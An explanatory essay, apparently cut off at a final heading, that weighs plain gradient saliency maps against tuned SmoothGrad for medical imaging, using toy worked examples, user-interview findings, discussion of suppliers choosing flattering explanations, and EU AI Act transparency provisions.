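# Plain gradient saliency or tuned SmoothGrad: choosing an explanation method when the stakes are high

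## What plain gradients and SmoothGrad compute, and what each asks of the user

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Each input feature (each pixel, in an image) gets a score, and high scores appear as bright spots. Users of these maps include researchers who evaluate new models and clinicians who use AI to help make decisions about patients (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, *Saliency Cards*, 2023).

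The simplest way to make a saliency map is to take the gradient of the model's output, which every neural-network library can already compute. This plain gradient needs no settings, but the map usually looks like static. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposed averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the image, which gives a much cleaner map. The user has to choose two numbers for this method, and different choices give different maps. In a hospital, where a misread map can contribute to a wrong diagnosis, it is not obvious which method a careful user should prefer.

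### The plain gradient

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a class score for each possible class, such as "gazelle" or "spoon", and predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency map is computed for one class score at a time, so the user first picks the class to explain, normally the predicted one.

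Nobody can look up the correct map, because infinitely many maps could account for the same prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain that this is because there is one prediction but as many unknown importance scores as there are features. Every method, including one with nothing to set, therefore has to assume something about what "importance" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and conclude that none is free of such assumptions.

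In the case of the plain gradient, the assumption is that a pixel matters if a tiny change to it changes the class score. Writing S(x) for the score of the chosen class on image x, the map is

M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

or, in words, the rate at which the score rises or falls as each pixel alone gets slightly brighter. Papers also call this the vanilla gradient or Simple-Grad. Very close to the image x the classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its pixels, and the map lists the weights.

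A classifier with only two pixels is small enough to work by hand. Let each pixel have a brightness between 0 and 1, and let the class score be

S = 2·x₁ + 6·max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

The first pixel always adds twice its brightness to the score. The second adds nothing until its brightness passes 0.5, and after that it raises the score steeply. Real image networks contain many such switches, called ReLUs. An image with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.45 has a score of 1.6. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 brings the score to 1.62, a rate of 2. Raising the second by 0.01 leaves the score at 1.6, a rate of 0. The plain gradient map is therefore (2, 0), and a reader would conclude that the second pixel is irrelevant.

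This is exactly right for tiny changes, but a larger change gives a different result. Brightening the second pixel by 0.15, to 0.6, raises the score by 0.6, twice as much as the same change to the first pixel. Sarpong and Commey list this among the method's known weaknesses, noting that a feature can have a large effect on the prediction but a gradient near zero wherever the score is locally flat.

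In a real network, all 150,528 derivatives come from a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the network's weights. The user has nothing to decide, so Bansal (2020), in *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters*, classes the plain gradient as an "exact" method, meaning one that in principle has no hyperparameters (settings that the user chooses and the model does not learn).

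Displaying the gradient as a picture does require some choices. Each pixel has three gradient values, one each for red, green and blue, and any of them can be negative. The classic method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps the largest absolute value of the three, while the greyscale display in the *Saliency Library*, from Google's PAIR research group, combines all three absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues also found that a few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, so the picture may be almost entirely black unless the software caps extreme values, for instance at the 99th percentile. SmoothGrad maps require the same choices, so these give neither method an advantage. But the heatmap a clinician sees depends on these display choices, even though computing the plain gradient requires no settings.

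### SmoothGrad, step by step

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one image with an average of gradients at many images close to it:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is a new array of random noise the same size as the image, with every value drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The two settings are the noise level σ and the sample size n, which is the number of noisy copies.

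The code in MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, shows the procedure in practice:

1. Find the range of values in the image, brightest minus darkest, and multiply it by 0.15 to get σ.
2. Draw random noise with that σ and add it to the image.
3. Compute the plain gradient of the class score at the noisy image.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 25 times with new noise each time, and combine the results into one map.

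The noise level σ sets how wide a neighbourhood of the image the SmoothGrad map describes, and at σ = 0 the map is the plain gradient. In the two-pixel classifier, noise with σ = 0.1, or 10 percent of the brightness range, pushes the second pixel past its threshold of 0.5 in about 31 percent of the copies. Its gradient is 6 in those copies and 0 in the others, which averages to about 1.85 over many copies. The first pixel's gradient is 2 in every copy, so the SmoothGrad map is about (2, 1.85), compared with (2, 0) for the plain gradient. At σ = 0.2, the second pixel crosses the threshold in about 40 percent of copies and the map becomes (2, 2.41), which ranks the second pixel above the first. Both values of σ are in the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

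The sample size controls how close the computed average comes to the value that infinitely many copies would give. With σ = 0.1 and only five copies, there is a 16 percent chance that none of them crosses the threshold, and the second pixel then scores 0, as it does under the plain gradient. In almost half of all runs, two or more copies cross, and the second pixel outranks the first even though its long-run average is lower. Using fifty copies instead of five reduces the scatter by a factor of about three, but the order is still wrong in more than a third of runs because the long-run averages, 1.85 and 2, are so close. Ranking pixels with clearly different scores takes far fewer copies.

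Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input range balanced the sharpness of the map against the structure of the original image, and that the maps changed little to the eye once n passed 50. They judged this by looking at example images because they considered the quantitative evaluation of saliency maps an unsolved problem. For the noise level, the paper shows maps of five gazelle photographs at a series of noise levels, each made with 50 copies, from a single network, Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. They also cautioned that the best noise level depends on the input. The advice is therefore a reasonable place to start with everyday photographs, but it carries much less weight for a chest X-ray. Because it is based on how the maps look, it also doesn't establish how well they describe the model.

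Users who don't set the noise level and number of copies get their software's defaults, which differ considerably. PAIR's library and MONAI both use 15 percent noise and 25 copies. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, makes five copies by default, and its *NoiseTunnel* documentation shows a default σ of 1.0. The DEEL explanation library makes 50 copies with a σ of 0.2. Researchers' choices vary too. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, reports 20 copies with a σ of 0.1.

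| Source | Noise level σ | Sample size n |
|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues, advice | 10–20% of the input range | little visible change above 50 |
| PAIR, default | 15% of the input range | 25 |
| MONAI, default | 15% of the input range | 25 |
| Captum, default | 1.0, in the units of the input | 5 |
| DEEL, default | 0.2, in the units of the input | 50 |
| *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 0.1 | 20 |

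The units in the middle column affect how much smoothing the user gets. If the user stores pixels as numbers from 0 to 1, a σ of 1.0 in input units equals the whole brightness range, which is five times the upper end of the 2017 advice. If the user stores them as numbers from 0 to 255, the same σ is less than half a percent of the range and gives almost no smoothing. A user who keeps the default settings can get either result.

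Libraries also differ in what they average. The 2017 formula averages the gradients with their signs, so positive and negative values can cancel. By default, MONAI squares each gradient, sums the squares and takes the square root, which removes the signs and gives extra weight to pixels whose gradient is occasionally very large. In the two-pixel example with σ = 0.1, the relative scores become 2 and 3.33 instead of 2 and 1.85, so the second pixel now ranks first even though σ and n are unchanged. Another common variant averages the absolute values. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is not the gradient of any smoothed model, whereas the signed average over infinitely many noisy copies of x is the exact gradient of a smoothed model whose score at x is the original model's average score over those copies. Two papers that both report "SmoothGrad, 15 percent noise, 25 samples" may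 therefore have computed different quantities.

### Terms for comparing the two

*Saliency Cards* gives a vocabulary for weighing such differences. Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that introduce saliency methods and 33 evaluations of them, then designed the saliency card, a standard form for documenting a method by ten attributes that users might care about. The attributes fall into three groups: methodology (how a method computes the map), sensitivity (how the map responds to changes in the input, the label or the model) and perceptibility (how a person reads the result). They separated the attributes because users have different needs, which interviews with nine users supported, and because no single method is likely to satisfy everyone.

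Hyperparameter dependence is how much a method's output depends on settings the user must choose. The plain gradient has no such settings, while SmoothGrad has at least σ and n. Integrated gradients, another widely used method, adds up the gradients at points along the straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual image. It then scales each pixel's total by how far that pixel differs from the baseline. The usual baseline is all black, so a black pixel scores zero however the model uses it. In MIT EECS's *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, Boggust warns that this could matter a lot in X-rays, where black can be meaningful.

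The plain gradient is deterministic, meaning it returns the same map every time for the same model, input and label. SmoothGrad draws new noise on each run, so its map varies between runs. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes the map repeatable, but the map then depends on which seed the user chose.

Determinism applies only to a single trained model. If a hospital's supplier retrains the same network on the same data from a different random starting point, the plain gradient may look quite different. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) found in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that gradients fluctuate considerably with this kind of training randomness. Stability means how little a map changes when something that should not matter changes, and a deterministic method can still be unstable. Woerl and colleagues also found that the amount of variation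 differs between methods, but that all the methods they tested, including SmoothGrad, could still produce qualitatively different maps.

Minimality is the degree to which a map avoids giving significant scores to unnecessary features. The plain gradient does badly here because it spreads importance over many pixels, and Boggust and colleagues note that SmoothGrad can improve minimality by reducing the noise. But a user checking whether a model relies on irrelevant details may prefer a less minimal map, showing every feature that had an influence, including the minor ones.

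Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model uses. Most people would put it first, as Boggust and colleagues report their interviewees often did. But researchers have devised many tests of faithfulness, and the same method commonly passes some and fails others. *Saliency Cards* therefore breaks the idea into narrower parts, such as whether the map changes when someone scrambles the model's weights or when the user asks about a different class. A claim that one map is "more faithful" than another means little without the name of the test.

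### The two methods side by side

Boggust and colleagues compared the methodology of 11 saliency methods. They took most of the entries from the original papers and measured the running times themselves. The entries for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad follow.

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Deterministic | Random, because of the added noise |
| Settings | None | Noise parameters and number of samples |
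| Running time | About a hundredth of a second | About 20 times as long |
| Works with | Models that give access to their gradients | Any saliency method, by averaging its maps |
| Meaning of a score | Change in the output for a small change to the feature | Average saliency over noisy versions of the input |

Boggust and colleagues measured the running times on one 224-by-224-pixel image and one standard network, ResNet50, using a single graphics processor and default settings. They give the plain gradient's time only to the nearest power of ten and expect the methods' relative speeds to vary with the implementation, model, settings and kind of data. SmoothGrad needs a separate backward pass for each noisy copy of the image, so Sarpong and Commey count n passes for SmoothGrad and one for the plain gradient. The factor of 20 follows fairly directly from this, since Boggust and colleagues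 timed PAIR's SmoothGrad code, which uses 25 copies by default. Using 50 copies should take roughly twice as long.

A radiologist looking at one scan won't notice the difference between a hundredth and a fifth of a second. But at these speeds, maps for a dataset of 100,000 images take about 17 minutes with the plain gradient and five and a half hours with SmoothGrad, which is still feasible overnight on one processor. Finding suitable settings for SmoothGrad is more of a burden than running it, and a table of running times doesn't include that work.

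Boggust and colleagues argue that the choice of method depends on the user. Default values can mislead people who lack the time or expertise to tune them, and settings chosen on one dataset can give confusing results on a different kind of data. This is a particular worry in medicine, where images often differ from those in research collections. They recommend that these users prioritise methods with low hyperparameter dependence, which favours the plain gradient. Where researchers have put enough time and resources into tuning, a method like SmoothGrad may be the better choice because it offers other things they want, such as minimality. This advice is based on reasoning, since the paper did not test a tuned SmoothGrad against a plain gradient on any task. Boggust and colleagues also warn that smoothing a map to make it more minimal may change the method's other attributes.

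## The case for a method with nothing to set

Supporters of the plain gradient can accept that its maps are noisy. They argue that a wrong setting in SmoothGrad is hard to notice. A radiographer can see that an X-ray is overexposed and take another, but a SmoothGrad map made with an unsuitable noise level looks like any other heatmap. The software gives no warning, and the clinician has no correct map to compare it with.

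Bansal and colleagues argue that an explanation should be reproducible and not vary with arbitrary settings. In experiments, they found SmoothGrad sensitive to both of its settings, and they warn that such sensitivity can damage a doctor's trust in a model's explanation.

### How a setting goes wrong unnoticed

People who use saliency methods may not check for a bad setting. Boggust and colleagues interviewed eight such users. All eight had chosen a method because it was popular in earlier work, and they rarely considered how the algorithms differed. Someone who chooses a method this way will probably use the library's default noise level without investigating it.

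A default noise level that suits research photographs can fail on a hospital scan. MONAI's default, for example, is 15 percent of the image's range. Suppose the tissue in a scan takes values from 0 to 1,000, which gives a σ of 150. If the next patient has a metal implant with a value of 3,000, the range triples and σ rises to 450. Although the setting is still 15 percent, the noise is now 45 percent of the tissue's range, more than twice the highest level advised in 2017.

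SmoothGrad's maps can also change from run to run because the noise is random. In the two-pixel classifier described earlier, with σ = 0.1 and five noisy copies, two runs on the same image disagree about which pixel ranks first roughly half the time. That is a hard case, but a clinician looking at a single map can't tell whether their image is one too.

The radiologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed worried that a map that shifts slightly between runs could skew the reading, since a small area of a radiograph can decide a diagnosis. Comparing several maps could also take too long, and the radiologist was uncomfortable with maps that vary because other medical technologies don't behave this way. One developer of saliency methods welcomed the randomness. A model may have several sufficient reasons for a prediction, and the developer hoped that varying maps would reveal more of them.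 That is much more useful to someone who spends days looking for flaws in a model than to someone reading a scan.

### The *Saliency Cards* interviews

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people by video for 30 to 60 minutes each: three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and the radiologist. They asked the eight who had experience with saliency methods what they used them for, how they chose one, and what they did when two gave conflicting results. They then asked whether each of the ten attributes on the saliency card was important to the person's work. The radiologist had never used a saliency method, so the interviewers covered only five attributes in that conversation and illustrated them with chest X-rays.

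The counts below come from the ratings Boggust and colleagues published for each person. A map has label sensitivity if it changes when the user asks about a different class, and model sensitivity if it changes when the model does. The radiologist discussed neither.

| Attribute | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter dependence | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Determinism | 3 | 5 | 1 |
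| Minimality | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Label sensitivity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Model sensitivity | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The radiologist, the consultant and one of the developers called hyperparameter dependence essential to consider, and none of the others dismissed it. The radiologist feared that a wrongly set parameter could have life-or-death consequences, and doubted that a software vendor would choose suitable values for medical data.

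Minimality, the main attraction of a smoothed map, did much worse. Four participants called it unimportant, including the radiologist, who was used to noise in medical images. This is surprising because method developers often assume that non-experts need a clean picture. Another of the four, a developer who checks what models wrongly rely on, preferred a less minimal map. The computational biologist disagreed, because colleagues had to interpret long amino acid sequences and a noisy map could leave them with hundreds of features to examine.

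These ratings support the case for the plain gradient, but only weakly. Four of the nine people came from the researchers' own professional network, and only one was a clinician. That clinician judged examples prepared by the interviewers and had never used such maps on patients. Even in a random sample of nine, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that nobody rated hyperparameter dependence unimportant if 28 percent of all users held that view. The study was designed to find out whether saliency cards help people choose a method, so it did not test whether the stated preferences lead to better decisions. More people also called label and model sensitivity essential than hyperparameter dependence. Most of these users wanted above all a map that responds to the model and the label, which a method without settings does not necessarily provide.

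### A fracture and a black baseline

Boggust and colleagues use an X-ray to show how a default can do harm. Their example concerns integrated gradients, whose formula for pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the scan and x′ is the baseline. The integral is the average gradient of the class score S along the straight line from baseline to scan, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the scan. The factor in front is the difference between the pixel's brightness in the two images. With an all-black baseline, x′ᵢ is 0. If the pixel is also black in the scan, xᵢ is 0 too, so the factor is 0 and the pixel scores 0 however large the gradient is.

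On an X-ray, a dark line through bright bone can be a fracture. Take an invented classifier that detects fractures from the contrast between two pixels:

S = 4·(x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ is the brightness of the bone and x₂ is the brightness of the crack. In a scan with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the fracture score is 3.2. The score depends on both pixels, since it would fall to zero if the crack were as bright as the bone. Three maps of this prediction follow.

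| Map | Bone pixel | Crack pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 3.2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.8 | 4 |

The plain gradient gives both pixels weights of the same size, and the minus sign on the crack's weight means that brightening the crack would lower the fracture score. With the black baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the bone and none to the crack. With a white baseline, it does nearly the reverse.

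Neither of the usual checks catches the problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), recommend confirming that the model's score for the baseline is close to zero. Both baselines pass, because an evenly black or white image has no contrast. The second check, described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is that the pixel scores add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's. Both maps pass this check too, with pixel scores that add up to 3.2.

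A crack on a real scan is more likely to be dark grey than pure black, but its score with a black baseline is still small. At a brightness of 0.05, the crack scores −0.2, a sixteenth the size of the bone's 3.2, even though the two gradients are still equal in size. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that maps made with a black baseline also mostly fail to highlight dark objects in ordinary photographs.

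The black baseline comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's discussion of object recognition, where a black image plausibly represents the absence of any object. Medical researchers then adopted it. The review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) calls a completely black image a suitable choice, although *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) had already rejected it for skin cancer. Melanomas are dark, so a black baseline would give the lesion almost no importance.

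*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that changing the baseline to another constant colour moves the blind spot to pixels of that colour. It proposes averaging over many baselines drawn from a dataset, but the user must then choose the dataset. The choice of baseline was still unsettled when *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) objected that a black or random-noise image is not a plausible medical input.

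The X-ray example shows how a default that is reasonable for photographs can be harmful when people use it on scans, and SmoothGrad's recommended noise level also comes from photographs. The example isn't evidence that SmoothGrad misses fractures, because SmoothGrad has no baseline and, on this classifier, returns the same map as the plain gradient at any noise level.

The example also shows a limit of the case for methods without settings, which can still have a bad assumption built into their formulas. Multiplying the plain gradient by the image is a method that Boggust and colleagues list as deterministic with no hyperparameters. On this scan it gives 3.2 for the bone and 0 for the crack, the same misleading result as the black baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. But this flaw is the same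 in every hospital, so one published warning covers all users, while a warning about a bad setting helps only those who know which setting their software uses.

### Who gets to choose

The errors described so far were unintentional, but a person who can choose the settings can also choose among explanations, and may have reasons to prefer one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines situations in which the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it want different things. Its standard example is a bank that must explain a refused loan to a customer who may contest the decision. The bank benefits from giving an explanation that the customer can't challenge, and has no incentive to reveal how its model works.

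Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation algorithms on one model's prediction for one person. One attributed the prediction strongly to the first of twelve features, while another gave most weight to the ninth. In a German credit dataset, they found that each individual had more than 100 different explanations of the form "the decision would have changed if these facts had been different". A single algorithm can also give different explanations when its parameters change. An auditor can rule out algorithms that ignore the model, but cannot establish which of two plausible explanations is more correct, so the bank can choose between them without falsifying anything.

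The same argument applies to SmoothGrad. A supplier that tries ten noise levels with twenty random seeds each has 200 maps of one scan, and can show the hospital the one whose bright spots fall most convincingly on the tumour. The supplier need not intend to deceive, since anyone tuning a product for demonstrations would tend to keep the settings that impress radiologists. The plain gradient gives one set of derivatives for each model, image and class, so an auditor with the model and the scan can recompute them and compare. To do the same for SmoothGrad, the auditor also needs the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the seed and the rule for combining the copies.

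Bordt and colleagues studied other explanation algorithms on tables of personal data, not gradient maps. They regard medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, because the company and the doctors both want the system to work. That seems right for everyday use, but interests are more likely to diverge when a supplier is trying to win a contract or a patient sues after a missed diagnosis.

Their results also show the limits of a method without settings, because the supplier still chooses the model, and two models that perform equally well can have different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. Retraining a single network can also change its gradients, so a supplier could train several versions and pick the one whose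 explanations it prefers. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who has access to the system should test its decisions directly and ignore the supplier's explanations. That advice still applies when the explanation method is fixed, although fixing it removes one way to steer the result.

### What EU law requires

Regulators could narrow this freedom by making suppliers disclose their settings. The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly require this in its main provisions on explaining and interpreting a system's output. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that a political agreement of 7 May 2026 confirmed that the Act's high-risk rules cover AI-enabled medical devices.

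The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a plain reading, a supplier could describe its heatmaps in the instructions without stating a noise level.

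Two other provisions come closer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, in its wording before the July 2026 amendments, requires suppliers' technical documentation to include the key design choices with their rationale, and an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret outputs. A regulator could reasonably ask for SmoothGrad's settings under either provision, but neither mentions the settings of an explanation method.

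Patients gain little from the Act's separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by certain AI-assisted decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. This right covers only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. A diagnostic system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device comes under Annex I, so the right does not apply.

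The high-risk duties have also not taken effect yet. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, dates them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. For now, a hospital that wants to know how a supplier made its heatmaps will have to ask or require the answer in the contract.

### The choices behind a plain gradient

An opponent can answer that the plain gradient has settings too, and that the software merely hides them. There are at least five.

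The software first has to differentiate something. Smilkov and colleagues use the class score, while Bansal and colleagues use the probability that the model calculates from all the class scores together. Both call the result a gradient map, but the two can disagree completely. Suppose a model has two classes, "fracture" and "no fracture". Brightening pixel A raises both scores at a rate of 3. Brightening pixel B raises the fracture score at a rate of 1 and lowers the other at the same rate. The class-score map for "fracture" is (3, 1), which puts A first. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is

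∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · (∂S₁/∂x − ∂S₂/∂x)

where S₁ is the fracture score and S₂ the other. At p = 0.9 the map is (0, 0.18). Pixel A has vanished, because raising both scores equally leaves the probability unchanged.

The software must then keep or discard the signs. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for everyday photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. For a dataset of handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient was a useful signal. X-rays may be more like the digits, because brightness in an X-ray has a physical meaning. In the fracture example, absolute values don't show that the crack matters because it is dark, and showing only positive values removes the crack altogether.

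Merging the colour channels can also produce misleading saliency values when a hospital feeds a grey scan to a network built for colour photographs. The software usually copies the scan into the red, green and blue channels, so brightening one pixel changes all three at once, and the effect on the score is the sum of the three derivatives. If these are 3, −2 and −1, they sum to zero, so small changes to the pixel have no effect on the score. A display that keeps the largest absolute value gives the pixel a 3, and one that adds the absolute values gives it a 6.

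The last two choices are the cap on extreme values and the colour scale. Capping a 224-by-224-pixel map at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same maximum brightness, and a small crack could lie entirely within that group. Many programs stretch the colour scale to fit each map, so a scan with uniformly tiny gradients can look as vivid as one with large gradients.

The objection is correct that "nothing to set" is an overstatement. The plain gradient has no averaging step to configure, but the user or the software still has to make the other five choices. SmoothGrad requires those five and adds its own. With just two options for each of the five shared choices, one model and one scan can produce 32 plain-gradient pictures. Three noise levels and three sample sizes raise that to 288 for SmoothGrad, even with a fixed seed. These totals don't measure how much each choice alters the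 picture, and a bad colour scale could mislead a reader more than a slightly wrong noise level.

Most of the shared choices are also easier to undo. A hospital that stores the raw derivatives can redraw the map later with or without signs, with a different cap, or in different colours. Changing SmoothGrad's noise level requires running the original model again, and the hospital may no longer have that model once the supplier has updated it.

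## The case for tuning SmoothGrad

Supporters of SmoothGrad reply that a map can be perfectly repeatable and still give the user very little information. The plain gradient measures how the class score responds to a tiny change at one image, and the response may be quite different at another image that looks identical. They think choosing a noise level is worth the trouble because the resulting map describes the model's behaviour over a neighbourhood of the image.

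### Gradients that swing between look-alike images

When Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, they argued that the usual training procedure rewards a network for picking the right class but does nothing to keep its derivatives steady from one image to the next. In a network with ReLUs, small changes to the image turn some of the ReLUs on or off, and the gradient jumps each time.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* demonstrates the effect by moving one photograph gradually towards a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The two look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly, even as a share of the largest derivative in the image. Plain gradient maps from the two ends could therefore score the pixel quite differently, although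 a user would see the same picture and prediction. The paper concludes that a local average of the gradient is more meaningful than its value at any one point.

The plot covers only one pixel in one image, and it doesn't fully support the argument. On either of the usual pixel scales, 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 is at most a tenth of the lowest recommended noise level. The gradient fluctuates sharply under changes to the image that are too small to see, which justifies some smoothing, but the recommended settings average over visibly grainy copies.

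*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) presents its explanation for the method's sharper maps as a conjecture and allows that they might look sharper for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. It also leaves open the possibility that the speckle in a plain gradient map is accurate, because the network relies on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) repeats the 2017 rationale and still treats the accuracy of the speckle as unsettled.

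### The model that SmoothGrad describes

There is also a mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on how the maps look. It uses the smoothed model mentioned earlier, whose score is the original model's average over all noisy copies:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

Here E means the average over every possible draw of the noise ε. The gradient of this smoothed model takes three steps to find:

1. Brighten pixel i by a small amount h, and write eᵢ for an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed score changes by E[S(x + h·eᵢ + ε)] − E[S(x + ε)].
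2. Both averages run over the same noise, so the change equals the average of the differences, E[S(x + h·eᵢ + ε) − S(x + ε)].
3. Divide by h and let h shrink to zero. Inside the average, the ratio becomes the original model's derivative at the noisy copy.

The result is

∂S_σ(x)/∂xᵢ = E[∂S(x + ε)/∂xᵢ]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side with its n copies, so with enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is the plain gradient of the smoothed model.

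The third step swaps a limit with an average, which isn't always allowed. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is enough that the score is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists, but *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing* (2025) points out that such points have zero probability under Gaussian noise, so a random copy almost never lands on one. The swap can fail when the score jumps. For example, a decision tree's score is flat between its jumps, so averaging its ordinary derivatives gives an empty map even where the smoothed score slopes. ReLU networks have no jumps, so the identity holds for them.

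The same gradient can also come from scores alone. In the notation used here, a formula from *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, becomes

∂S_σ(x)/∂xᵢ = E[S(x + ε)·εᵢ] / σ²

A pixel therefore gets a high SmoothGrad value if the class score tends to be high in the noisy copies where the noise brightened that pixel. That value is also the pixel's slope in a linear model fitted to the class scores of a very large number of noisy copies. SmoothGrad is thus the best linear summary of the model across the neighbourhood, rather than at a single point like the plain gradient.

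Computing the map from scores would be wasteful, because the sampling error grows with the number of input values. The formulas in *The Cost of Mismatch* give an error vector about 55 times as long as the gradient for 50 copies of a 224-by-224 colour image, even when the score is linear. SmoothGrad's average of gradients has no sampling error in that case.

The identity lets us interpret σ as the size of the brightness changes the user is asking about. Wang and colleagues call for research on explanation methods that have either no hyperparameters or clearly interpretable ones, and a supporter can argue that σ is clearly interpretable. On this view, the plain gradient also has a noise level, fixed at zero. A clinician who wonders what the model would do if a shadow on the lung were visibly lighter is asking about a nonzero change.

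However, SmoothGrad doesn't quite answer the clinician's question either, because its noise changes each pixel independently, while lightening a shadow changes thousands of neighbouring pixels together.

### A score with ripples

A one-pixel example shows how much difference the smoothing can make. Let the score be

f(x) = x + 0.05·sin(40x)

The first term rises steadily with brightness. The second adds a ripple that is 0.05 high and repeats every 0.157. As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to about 1.04, so the overall slope is close to 1.

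The plain gradient is 1 + 2·cos(40x), which is 3 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 0.079. A user with the first image would think the pixel is three times as influential as it is overall. A user with the second, slightly brighter image would think brightening the pixel lowers the score.

Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves the steady part alone and shrinks the ripple:

smoothed gradient = 1 + 2·exp(−800σ²)·cos(40x)

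| | At x = 0 | At x = 0.079 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.05 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of absolute gradients, σ = 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The ripple is tiny in the score but dominates the gradient because differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency. Here the frequency is 40, so a ripple of 0.05 in the score becomes 2 in the gradient. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove a general version of this in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They describe the gradient as a filter that amplifies fast variation and the added noise as a filter that damps it, and they offer this as one reason plain gradient maps look so speckled.

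Together, the two filters favour a middle band of frequencies. Among ripples of equal height, the signed average responds most strongly to those with frequency 1/σ. At σ = 0.1, these ripples repeat about every 0.63 units of brightness, and much finer ones disappear. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that a map from a single band can mislead, so a user who tunes σ is also choosing which of the model's behaviour to leave out.

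The example favors SmoothGrad because it assumes the ripple is unimportant. If a network did base its decision on fine variation, SmoothGrad would erase the variation that the plain gradient shows. The fidelity error at x = 0 is 2, the distance between 3 and 1, but the calculation doesn't determine whether this is a loss or an improvement. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes the same tension in real networks, where smoothing makes maps more stable under retraining but can move them further from the plain gradient.

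The SmoothGrad figures in the table also assume unlimited copies. At σ = 0.1, the gradients at individual copies have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the average of n copies has a typical error of 1.41/√n. This error is 0.63 for five copies, Captum's default, 0.20 for 50, and 0.10 for 200. With five copies, about 6 percent of runs would give the pixel a negative score.

The sample size is much easier to choose than the noise level, because using more copies reduces the expected error and the only drawback is longer computing time. The user can also estimate the remaining error from the scatter among the copies. If software displayed that estimate beside the heatmap, a clinician would have some warning when a map came from too few copies, but not when σ was unsuitable.

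### Averages of absolute values

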